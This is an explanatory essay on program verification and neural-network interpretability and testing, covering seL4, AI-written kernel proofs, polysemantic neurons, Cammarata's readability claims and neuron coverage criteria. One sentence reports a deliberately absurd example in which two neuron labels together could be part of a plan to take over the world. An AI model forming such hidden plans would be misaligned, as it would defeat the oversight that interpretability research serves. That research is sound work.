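A mathematical proof avoids much of this because it covers every input without listing the paths. The best-known proof of a large program is for seL4, a kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a fault there can damage anything else on the machine.

Klein and colleagues proved that the C code always behaves as a formal specification of the kernel requires. They did this in layers, each more detailed than the one above. For example, when the kernel chooses which program runs next, the most abstract specification requires only that it pick any program that is ready to run, or idle. A more detailed specification describes a search through queues in order of priority, and the C code carries out that search with pointers and arrays. For each pair of neighbouring layers, the team proved that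 every step of the lower one matches a step that the upper one allows. As with Turing's assertions, checking single steps covers runs of any length.

The first stage of the proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the detailed one, and roughly half concerned bugs. Some of these bugs were missing checks on what users send to the kernel, and coverage tools can't report absent branches like these. The second stage uncovered 160 bugs in the C code, of which testing, early use and other analysis had found only 16.

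The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Designing, writing and documenting the kernel took about two and a half person-years. The proof is 200,000 lines long, and a program called Isabelle verified every logical step. Changing the kernel can also take a lot of work. One new feature changed less than 5 percent of the code but broke assumptions used throughout the proof, and repairing the proof took about one person-year.

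The proof also rests on assumptions. It originally assumed that the compiler translates C correctly, but an automatic tool now checks the machine code directly for some processors. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions. Users must trust the hardware, a few hundred lines of assembly code, and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. They must also trust that devices with direct access to memory don't overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets don't leak between programs doesn't cover leaks through timing. The original proof covered only a single processor, and the designers allowed interrupts only at a few chosen points, so they avoided most of the problem of concurrency.

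The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since the proof was finished in 2009. Over the same period, users and developers found small defects in every category of unverified code, including the start-up code and versions for several processors. The claim is the project's own, but the contrast between verified and unverified parts of the same kernel is good evidence that the proof helped. The developers still test the verified code to check that the specification describes what they wanted.

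### More code than people can read

Proof on this scale has been rare, and most teams have relied on tests and on colleagues reading the code. AI is now putting code review under strain. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, as measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product.

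The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. He et al. attribute a factor of about 1.46 to AI use after allowing for company-wide changes. By the end, the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored, and the typical pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

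| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The total number of changes more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. Reviewers coped mainly by approving more changes without comment.

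The company's quality figures changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. He et al. read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such figures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The merge rate is especially weak evidence, because more lenient review would raise it. The figures also don't show whether the AI reviewers catch what people would have caught, and He et al. note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate these reviewers. The data also come from only one company, which has unusually generous AI budgets.

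AI may also reduce this burden by writing proofs. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it, so nobody has to read the proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write most of their xv6 proof. The proof is 1.6 million lines long for a kernel of 6,657 lines, and the project took 102 days, including the time to build the framework. They also found 11 bugs in xv6. The work still took human effort, and the two researchers' instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. Their theorem also differs from seL4's, so the 102 days can't be compared directly with seL4's 20 person-years, but the difference is still striking, particularly because xv6 wasn't designed to be verified.

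Other projects in 2026 report similar savings. In *SafeJIT* (2026), agents supervised by one researcher took four weeks to write and verify an engine that translates programs into machine code as they run. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports that using agents to write and prove security software cut costs by a factor of 20 to 40. Both figures come from the developers themselves. Small models are also improving. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one that a company could run on its own machines, and it proved 51.67 percent of 660 theorems from the seL4 project.

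*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 software projects, each with a fixed specification, and asked them to write both the code and the proofs. The best agent completed 27 projects, and ten were not completed by any agent. These failures occurred mostly where a proof depended on facts about several parts of the program at once. The agents tended to work on each statement separately when they needed to develop a shared set of intermediate results.

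Ye and colleagues also let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong. These proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed while preparing the tasks. People therefore still have to read specifications closely, even when a machine checks that the code meets them. For example, the main xv6 theorem limits what text the system may print after a user types a command, but doesn't require it to print anything. A kernel that never printed anything would satisfy the theorem, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich also point to an ordinary test, in which someone starts the system, types "echo hello world" and sees whether the words appear.

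## Why does a trace of a neural network not show its logic?

In all the programs so far, from the alert function to the seL4 kernel, people wrote the decisions, and a trace shows which of them led to a result. Engineers can record a trace of a neural network just as easily. It contains every number the network computed, and anyone with the weights can check each one by hand, but it doesn't include a reason for the result that a person could compare with a requirement.

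### One path for every input

The code that runs a simple network takes only a few lines. Here, "relu" replaces negative numbers with zero.

```
run_network(numbers, layers):
    for each layer in layers:
        numbers = layer.weights × numbers + layer.constants
        if this is not the last layer:
            numbers = relu(numbers)
    return numbers
```

Each round of the loop computes one layer. The number of rounds and the outcome of the single decision depend on the number of layers, not on the input. Photos of a cat and a couch therefore take the same path, and a test with either one executes every line. An engineer can also turn a cat recogniser into a collision warning by loading different weights, without changing the code.

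Large language models add other kinds of arithmetic and repeat the calculation for each new piece of text. Some, called mixture-of-experts models, run only a few of their blocks (the "experts") at a time, so different inputs take different routes. But learned weights determine which experts run, so a trace shows which route the model took but not why.

This table shows a trace of the small collision network described earlier, which uses made-up weights. Both aircraft are closing at 20 metres per second.

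| Step | Aircraft at 80 metres | Aircraft at 290 metres |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron's total | 2.18 | 0.29 |
| First neuron's activation | 2.18 | 0.29 |
| Second neuron's total | −1.54 | −0.07 |
| Second neuron's activation | 0 | 0 |
| Output | 2.67 | −0.165 |
| Alert | on | off |

Like a trace from Turing's machine, this record is complete and exact. But the network has no step that compares the distance with a limit, whereas the alert function compared it with 500.

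With only two neurons, a reader can work out the limit with algebra. The alert turns on below about 278 metres for aircraft closing at 20 metres per second, about 203 metres at 10 metres per second, and about 121 metres for an aircraft that keeps its distance. None of these limits appears among the weights, because each depends on several weights. Raising the first neuron's constant from 2.1 to 2.2 moves all three limits, to about 289, 210 and 129 metres. A reviewer who wanted the limit to be 500 metres at every speed could not fix it by correcting a single number.

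Such algebra soon becomes impractical. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes the inside of a modern AI system as matrices of billions of numbers that perform important cognitive tasks in ways that aren't obvious.

### Neurons as branches

The code has no branches that depend on the input, but the neurons behave somewhat like branches. A ReLU neuron is on if its total is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on for a given input, and it is the closest thing a network has to a path. As long as the pattern stays the same, each neuron either passes its total on unchanged or contributes nothing, so the network reduces to a single formula of multiplications and additions.

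A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show this:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

| First neuron | Second neuron | When this happens | Formula for y |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x₁ is larger | x₁ − x₂ |
| off | on | x₂ is larger | x₂ − x₁ |
| off | off | the inputs are equal | 0 |
| on | on | never | none |

The two neurons can't both be on, because x₁ would have to be both larger and smaller than x₂. This combination is like an infeasible path in code, such as the one that required the aircraft to be both closer than 500 metres and farther than 800.

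Inputs of 7 and 4 give totals of 3 and −3, so the output is 3. Inputs of 4 and 7 give totals of −3 and 3, and the output is again 3. The network always computes the distance between its two inputs, |x₁ − x₂|. One neuron measures how far x₁ exceeds x₂, the other measures how far x₂ exceeds x₁, and the distance appears only in the sum of their outputs. A reader with only the trace for 7 and 4 could just as well conclude that the network subtracts the second number from the first.

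An activation pattern also explains less than a path does. In the alert function, all aircraft that follow the same path get the same result. In the collision network, the aircraft at 80 metres and the one at 290 metres have the same pattern, with the first neuron on and the second off. The network uses the formula y = −1.35·x₁ + 0.6·x₂ + 2.55 for both, but the alert turns on for only one.

The number of possible patterns of active and inactive neurons grows as quickly as the number of paths in ordinary code. Stanford Engineering's *Finally, a peek inside the ‘black box’ of machine learning systems* describes a network with six layers of 50 neurons, from research on a next-generation air traffic control system. Its 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ conceivable patterns, more than the number of atoms in the universe. Guy Katz, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, says in the article that in a neural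 network, unlike in traditional software, "there won't be any logical flow that a human can understand".

Most of these patterns never occur. Suppose a network has two inputs and one layer of 50 neurons. If all possible inputs are plotted on a plane, each neuron switches between on and off along a straight line. Fifty lines divide a plane into at most 1,276 regions, so at most 1,276 of the 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) patterns can occur. With more inputs and layers the count is higher, but a tool can still skip many impossible patterns. The Stanford team's proof tool, Reluplex, had to examine only about a million cases for the 300-neuron network.

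Even a short list of patterns would not explain the network's decisions, though. In ordinary software, a reader can compare a branch such as "if muted" with a requirement about muting. In the 300-neuron network, most branches depend on whether a weighted sum of 50 other activations is above zero, and that sum does not appear in any requirement. This breaks the link between requirement and code that DO-178 relies on. To restore that link, someone would have to find out what each neuron stands for.

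### Neurons with several meanings

Researchers look for a neuron's meaning by running many inputs through the network and collecting the ones that strongly activate the neuron. If every picture of a dog does so and nothing else does, the neuron presumably represents dogs.

Some neurons are this simple, but many don't seem to be. A well-known example is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014, where one neuron fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated.

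The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is anything a person could name, such as "dog", "dog's face" or "left-facing curve". If each feature needed its own neuron, n neurons could represent only n features, but they can represent many more if features share neurons. *what are polysemantic neurons*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates this larger number at roughly e^(C·n), where C depends on how much overlap between features the network can tolerate.

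*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. The arithmetic is simplest if the concepts lie evenly around a circle and activations can be negative. "Dog" is then the pair of activations (1, 0), "apple" is (0.31, 0.95), "heart" is (−0.81, 0.59), and the other two concepts each have their own pair.

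The drawback of sharing neurons is that the network can confuse concepts. If a picture contains both a dog and a heart, the two pairs add up to (0.19, 0.59), which points in the same direction as "apple" at about 60 percent of its strength. The network could therefore detect an apple that isn't there. If dogs and hearts rarely appear together, this mistake is rare, and a network may still do better overall by sharing neurons.

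Polysemantic neurons don't prove that superposition is happening. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, treats superposition as one explanation for them. If a network has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features, but this can also happen in a network with enough neurons for all its features. Suppose a network has two features, a and b, and two neurons that compute a + b and a − b. Both neurons respond to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features, and halving the sum of the two activations recovers a exactly.

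A polysemantic neuron makes a trace hard to interpret, whatever the cause. Knowing that the InceptionV1 neuron fired doesn't tell the reader whether the picture showed a cat or a car. If the cause is superposition, the reader would first have to separate the overlapping features. Many researchers therefore train a second network to do this and look for circuits among the features it finds.

Early results for language models were discouraging. In 2023, an OpenAI project had GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2 XL. Only 5,203 explanations, or 1.7 percent, accounted for more than half of the variation in their neuron's activity.

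### Are neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. He had started the OpenAI project and helped write the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. He now works at Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally.

Cammarata now explains the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also fires for fox faces, V-shaped flames and the corners of pool tables, while round shapes push its activation the other way. This explains why cats and cars share a neuron, but the trace alone still doesn't show which one was in the picture. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear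 that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

Cammarata also revisits the circuit that he and his colleagues had presented as an example of superposition. The network seemed to spread a car feature across a group of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

Cammarata thinks the original InceptionV1 was hard to read mostly because of flaws in its design. He and his colleagues had found almost no neurons they could interpret in its last layer. After he changed the design but kept the size and training data, he could easily interpret 99 to 100 percent of them. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were readable too. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had a neuron for each kind. If superposition were the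 cause, the smaller networks would be expected to have more neurons that mix unrelated things. This is a good test of the idea, although Cammarata himself judged what counted as easy to interpret.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining odd combinations to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding to things related to its first meaning as training continues. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In another model, a neuron for "pr" also fired on strings of apparently random characters. These were encoded web addresses that, when decoded, contained words with "pr".

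The Hindustan Times reports that he sampled 500 neurons at random from the language model GPT-2 XL and, using current AI tools, judged that about 70 percent have just one main meaning. Sampling chance could shift that result by about four points either way. In his preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger language model, about 90 percent had one main job, another 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained.

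The 90 percent figure refers to what Cammarata calls poles, not to whole neurons. Neurons in these models can have negative as well as positive activations, and the audit counts each side as a separate pole. A neuron with one function on its positive side and an unrelated one on its negative side would therefore count as two clean poles.

The result also depends on how the auditors treat weak activations. For example, one neuron fires strongly for the Titanic and weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. Cammarata warns against treating a single score as very precise, since it changes with such choices and with what counts as "one thing". He says he included a number mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

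The blogger thezvi adds in *I Can See Everything* that the rise from 1.7 to 90 percent doesn't compare like with like. The figures come from different models and measure different things. The 2023 project tested how well a written explanation predicted a neuron's activity, while the audit checked whether a pole had one main job. Even the 70 percent for GPT-2 XL, the same model that the 1.7 percent comes from, isn't directly comparable with that figure.

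Some people at AI companies called the essay a historic breakthrough, but specialists were more reserved. Neel Nanda, who leads this kind of research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks that the essay's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still seem to have more than one.

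Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports two other objections. Christopher Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center writes that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the most capable models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

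Hilton's and Cammarata's figures can both be roughly right because they describe different things. Someone could know the main subject of 90 percent of a model's neurons and still understand almost nothing about how the model uses them to write an answer.

Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the claim that networks are readable. Goodfire's *intentional design* describes the company as developing the science and technology to steer how models train, and IBTimes UK reports that it was worth $1.25 billion in February 2026. This interest makes tests by others more valuable, but it isn't a reason to reject the evidence.

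### Tests after the essay

The technical paper that Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November 2026. It studies the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is not the model in his audit. Cammarata is one of the authors, all of whom work at Goodfire.

They first tested how much of the neurons' activity matters. For each token, a piece of text about the length of a word, they kept the strongest 7.8 percent of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9 percent. Someone explaining a result could therefore leave out most of the weak activations. But a small average increase in loss can hide large errors on a few inputs, and safety requirements often concern unusual inputs.

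Tigges and colleagues then studied what each neuron does in the model by tracing which earlier neurons made it fire and which later neurons used its output. They grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. For instance, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, so their conclusion is more cautious than the essay's title.

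Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways:

- Another model used the description to judge whether a passage would make the neuron fire. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. This is a fairly easy comparison, since random text will rarely be about anything close to the neuron's subject.
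- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations, token by token. Substituting these for the real ones repaired 73 percent of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the most that such a repair could achieve.
- A model used the description to write new text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation is the most demanding of these tests, because the description has to be good enough to replace part of what the neuron does. However, the simulation only covers strong activations. These results are also much better than OpenAI's in 2023, although the tests differ.

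Evidence from outside Goodfire came two weeks later in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. It examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have no obvious connection, but the tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". An existing automatic description of when the neuron fires didn't mention the name.

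Cammarata describes a similar case with the Titanic neuron. Many of its apparently unrelated functions were cases where the next word was "boat". The analysis tool had missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's view that neurons are readable, but it doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning, because a neuron could add one concept in some texts and an unrelated concept in others without ever adding both at once.

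### Names, numbers and combinations

If these results hold up, researchers may be able to supply the names that a network's trace lacks, which would remove one obstacle to reading it. A reader could then see "Colorado" or "V shape" beside a neuron's activation, just as they see "muted" in the alert function. Such a label is less exact than a variable name, because researchers infer a neuron's meaning from examples, while the programmer decides what "muted" means.

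Even if every neuron had a good label, the number of neurons would be another obstacle. At one minute per neuron, a person would need about two and a half years of full-time work just to read the labels for GPT-2 XL, and the most capable models have millions of neurons. AI agents can write and sort the labels, but someone then has to decide how far to trust the agents.

Leaving out weak activations reduces the number of neurons to read for each token, but that number still grows with the size of the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the 2.9 percent limit on added loss to 23 open models of different sizes. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the largest model still needed about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest. The post is unreviewed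 and its author is pseudonymous, so the figures need confirmation.

Neurons also work in combination, which can make even a tiny network hard to understand. In the network that computes |x₁ − x₂|, each neuron can be described exactly. One computes "how far x₁ is ahead" and the other "how far x₂ is ahead". A reader still has to see how the output combines them to learn that the network measures distance. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and most behaviour probably depends on larger groups.

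Shone and Dunlap's work on facts shows this in a real model. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, and no single neuron held the fact. Most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to the fact, which is encouraging for anyone trying to interpret them. But someone looking for the part of the network responsible for a wrong answer may still have to consider many neurons together.

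The most worrying combinations for safety are ones that nobody has thought to check. The Hindustan Times illustrates Nanda's concern with a deliberately absurd example, in which a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Neither neuron's label would warn a reader about the combination.

Researchers also describe neurons based on text they have run through the model, while safety often depends on how the model handles text nobody expected. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that one original purpose of this research was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and also points out that nobody outside the leading AI companies can tell whether Goodfire's methods work on those companies' unpublished models. Newsroom America reports that Cammarata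 himself considers it an open question how important combinations are.

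## Can path coverage be carried over to neural networks?

Researchers borrowed the idea of coverage from ordinary software to test neural networks without knowing what the neurons stood for. This was years before anyone claimed to have labels for most of a network's neurons. Statement coverage is useless for this because a single input executes every line of a simple network's code, so they measured coverage by neurons instead of lines.

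The 2017 paper "DeepXplore" introduced a testing tool for neural networks and proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests covers. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test raises its activation above a threshold, often zero.

Full neuron coverage, where at least one test switches on each neuron, can be very easy to achieve. The network y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) computes the distance between two numbers. The input (1, 0) switches on the first neuron and (0, 1) the second, so two tests give 100 percent coverage. If training had produced x₂ − 2x₁ in the second neuron instead, the same two tests would still give full coverage, and the network would return the right answer, 1, for both. But for (4, 7) it would return 0 instead of 3.

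Real networks can be almost as easy to cover. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon, 2019) cites an experiment by the developers of DeepCover, another testing tool, in which 25 random inputs came close to full neuron coverage. Sekhon reached 100 percent with only two inputs on LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits, but could still find many inputs on which LeNet-1 and similar networks disagreed, which suggests that at least one of them was wrong.

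### Finer measures

Later criteria take into account how strongly a neuron fires. Several use the neuron's training range, which runs from its lowest to its highest activation on the training data. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports the coverage that standard test sets achieve. The table shows its results for LeNet-1 and for TinyTaxiNet, which uses a camera image to estimate an aircraft's distance from the runway's centre line and the angle between its heading and that line.

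| Criterion | What counts as covered | LeNet-1 | TinyTaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | a neuron whose activation exceeds 0 | 100% | 68% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | a neuron whose activation exceeds 0.75 | 24% | 53% |
| Multisection coverage, 10 sections | a tenth of a neuron's training range, if an activation falls within it | 95% | 62% |
| Multisection coverage, 1,000 sections | a thousandth of that range, likewise | 60% | 44% |
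| Boundary coverage | the region above or below a neuron's training range | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Strong activation coverage | the region above that range only | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| Top-10 coverage | a neuron that is among the ten most active in its layer | 89% | 52% |

The same 10,000 test images cover all of LeNet-1's neurons or less than a quarter of them, depending on the threshold above which a neuron counts as active. A statement in ordinary code either runs or doesn't, but for a neural network someone has to choose that threshold and the number of sections to divide each neuron's output range into, and no requirement specifies either value.

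A low score is also hard to interpret. Usman and colleagues attribute the tiny boundary scores to the test images being similar to the training images. Raising those scores to 100 percent would require pushing every neuron's activation outside the range seen in training, which might take images that no aircraft's camera would record.

### Pairs of neurons

Sun, Huang and Kroening (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, adapted MC/DC, the aviation criterion under which tests must show that each condition can change a decision on its own. They treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. In their closest analogue, sign-sign coverage, two tests cover a pair of neurons if three things happen between one test and the other:

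- The earlier neuron switches between on and off.
- Every other neuron in its layer stays as it was.
- The later neuron also switches.

Three variants replace one or both of the switches with a large change in value.

In the small collision network from earlier, three tests are enough to cover both connections to the output, if a positive output counts as "on".

| Test | Distance | Closing speed | First neuron | Second neuron | Alert |
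|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 metres | 20 metres per second | on | off | on |
| 2 | 400 metres | 30 metres per second | off | off | off |
| 3 | 200 metres | 0 | on | on | off |

Only the first neuron switches between tests 1 and 2, and only the second switches between tests 1 and 3. The alert changes both times. This matches the three tests MC/DC needed for "distance < 500 and closing".

But suppose the network must give an alert for every closing aircraft less than 300 metres away. It passes all three tests, yet it gives no alert for an aircraft 290 metres away that is closing at 20 metres per second. MC/DC can miss a wrong limit in conventional code too, but a tester can read that limit and test on either side of it.

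Sun and colleagues' tool, DeepCover, finds tests in much the same way as symbolic execution. When the activation pattern is fixed, the network is a single formula that a solver can handle quickly. The tool starts from a known input, keeps part of its activation pattern, adds the on/off settings the test needs, and uses the solver to find the nearest input that fits.

On ten small digit-reading networks, these tests covered 87 to 100 percent of the neuron pairs. Between 6 and 19 percent of the test pairs revealed an adversarial example, an input changed so slightly that the network's answer should stay the same but doesn't. For larger networks, Sun and colleagues used a faster search that can miss solutions. It found a slightly altered picture of a traffic light that the image-recognition network VGG16 labelled "lipstick".

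Scaling this up to language models would be difficult. GPT-2 XL, which is small by current standards, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or about 1.9 billion pairs in neighbouring layers. Sekhon also objects that the criterion assumes a simple layered network and doesn't carry over to networks with attention, the mechanism language models use to relate parts of a text to each other.

### Paths built from influential neurons

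The most literal version of path coverage would require testing every activation pattern. Sun and colleagues discuss such a criterion, called safety coverage, and consider it computationally intractable.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, reduce the number of paths by first extracting a simpler decision structure from the network. Their method, neuron path coverage, has four steps:

1. They take one training image and work backwards from the network's output, dividing the output score among the neurons in each layer according to how much each contributed.
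2. They keep the neurons with the largest contributions in each layer. Together these form the image's "critical decision path".
3. They do the same for every training image, group similar paths within each class, and merge each group into one typical path. One group might contain yellow cats and another brown cats.
4. They compare the path of each new test with the typical path of the nearest group.

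One version of the criterion counts a test toward coverage if its path runs through different neurons from the typical path, which roughly corresponds to new control flow in an ordinary program. The other counts a test if it produces different activation values along the typical path, which roughly corresponds to new data.

To check that the paths matter, Xie and colleagues masked the outputs of the neurons along them, which changed 98.9 percent of predictions on average. This is good evidence that the neurons influence the result, but it doesn't show what rule they carry out. Suppose a network has learned to recognise cats by the sofas they sit on. It would make that mistake on many training images, so the method would treat the path behind it as typical. A tester would see that the path had been covered and still not know that it was wrong.

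### Do high scores mean more faults found?

Adding any tests can raise coverage, so a rise after adding adversarial inputs does not show that coverage detects such inputs. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, noticed that researchers had drawn that conclusion in earlier evaluations, making the same mistake as many studies of code coverage. On ResNet-20, an image classifier, 5,000 ordinary images gave multisection coverage of 58.5 percent. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.8 percent, while adding 5,000 more ordinary images raised it to 64.5 percent.

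Chen and colleagues compared test sets of the same size, as Inozemtseva and Holmes had done for Java programs in 2014. For each of nine networks for images, driving and speech, they made sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 inputs that mixed ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. They checked whether sets with a larger adversarial share had higher coverage. They used several methods of producing adversarial inputs, which gave 29 combinations of network and method.

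The results were poor for all five neuron criteria tested. With sets of 1,000 inputs, multisection coverage reached a correlation of at least 0.4 in only one of the 29 combinations, and the correlation was negative in 13. Strong activation coverage did best, with five combinations at 0.4 or above.

Sign-sign coverage takes so long to compute that Chen and colleagues tried it in only one small experiment, with 200 test sets of 1,000 images on a version of VGG-16 that sorts small pictures into ten classes. Sets with more adversarial images tended to have lower coverage (correlation −0.54). One experiment on one network is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that this MC/DC analogue does better.

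These correlations mostly concern adversarial inputs, but networks also make mistakes on ordinary ones. When Chen and colleagues used only ordinary inputs and counted the network's wrong answers, no coverage criterion reached a correlation of 0.4 on any network. They point out that many of the networks made few mistakes on ordinary inputs, so the test sets hardly differed in their share of errors. This part of the study is therefore a weak test of coverage.

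Surprise coverage did better. It measures how unusual a test's activations are compared with those from the training data, divides the scale from least to most surprising into sections, and counts the sections that the tests reach. The better of its two versions had correlations of at least 0.4 on five of the nine networks. However, the result depended heavily on the scale's upper limit, which testers have no rule for choosing. When Chen and colleagues lowered the limit to exclude the most surprising inputs, one of the correlations for ResNet-20 went from 0.71 to −0.86.

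Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, tested coverage criteria on ordinary images, using four datasets and five networks. Many wrong answers can have the same cause, so they grouped similar errors and counted each group as one fault. They found no correlation between the coverage criteria and the number of faults.

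The variety of the test images did correlate with faults. Aghababaeyan and colleagues describe each image by a list of numbers from a separate, already trained network, and treat each list as an arrow in space. The diversity score is the squared volume of the shape the arrows span. Similar images score low because their arrows nearly coincide, which makes the shape almost flat, and the score rises as the images become more different. Computing it doesn't require running the network under test.

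Some of this agreement may arise because the diversity score and the grouping of errors both start from features of the images, so errors from a more varied test set would tend to fall into more groups. Aghababaeyan and colleagues validated their groups, but the result would be stronger with faults identified in another way.

### What coverage may still be good for

Defenders of neuron coverage can argue that finding faults is the wrong standard for judging it. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out that in ordinary software, a single failing test usually has less coverage than a large suite of passing ones. A test set full of adversarial images could likewise find many faults while exercising little of the network's normal behaviour.

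On this view, coverage should indicate functional diversity, meaning how many kinds of behaviour the tests exercise. There is some support for this in Xie and colleagues' finding that their path criteria give lower scores to test sets whose answers fall mostly into a few classes. They also report that the criteria can distinguish between test sets of the same size with different numbers of natural errors, which the older criteria did poorly. Usman and colleagues suspect that TinyTaxiNet's low scores reflect a lack of variety in its test images, which came from a simulator. A low score is then a reason to look for missing tests, much as it is for ordinary code.

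Coverage can also guide the search for new tests, as DeepCover's adversarial examples show. Even if a criterion measures a finished test set poorly, a tool can use it to find inputs that nobody had tried.

Kim and colleagues accept this use, but their review shows how hard it is to design a sound criterion. They examined Neural Coverage, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023 and found to outperform its rivals in experiments. It measures how widely the activations in each layer spread and how they vary together, and it needs no thresholds.

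Adding tests can lower the score. If a neuron outputs 10 and −10 on two tests, the variance, a standard measure of spread, is 100. Adding two tests on which it outputs 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, although the larger set includes both original tests. To avoid this, Yuan and colleagues ignored any tests that don't raise the score, but that makes the score depend on the order of the tests. Starting with 5 and −5 gives 25, and adding 10 and −10 raises it to 62.5, but starting with 10 and −10 gives 100, and the other two tests are then ignored.

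Kim and colleagues found that changing the order could lower the score by up to 10.42 percent on real networks. The score also has no maximum, so a team can't tell when it has tested enough. Dividing activations into sections would solve these problems, but it would bring back the arbitrary choices that Neural Coverage was meant to avoid.

### Why a neuron is not a branch

Kim and colleagues attribute this dilemma to the lack of separate, well-defined units in a network. A tester can count a program's statements and branches, but a neuron's activation can take any value in a continuous range.

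Even with a good way to divide that range, the units would have no link to the requirements. When tests leave a branch of ordinary code unexecuted, the team can check that branch against the requirements, but they can't do the same for a neuron in TinyTaxiNet that no test activates. The neuron might be useless, or it might respond to a wet runway that the simulator never produced.

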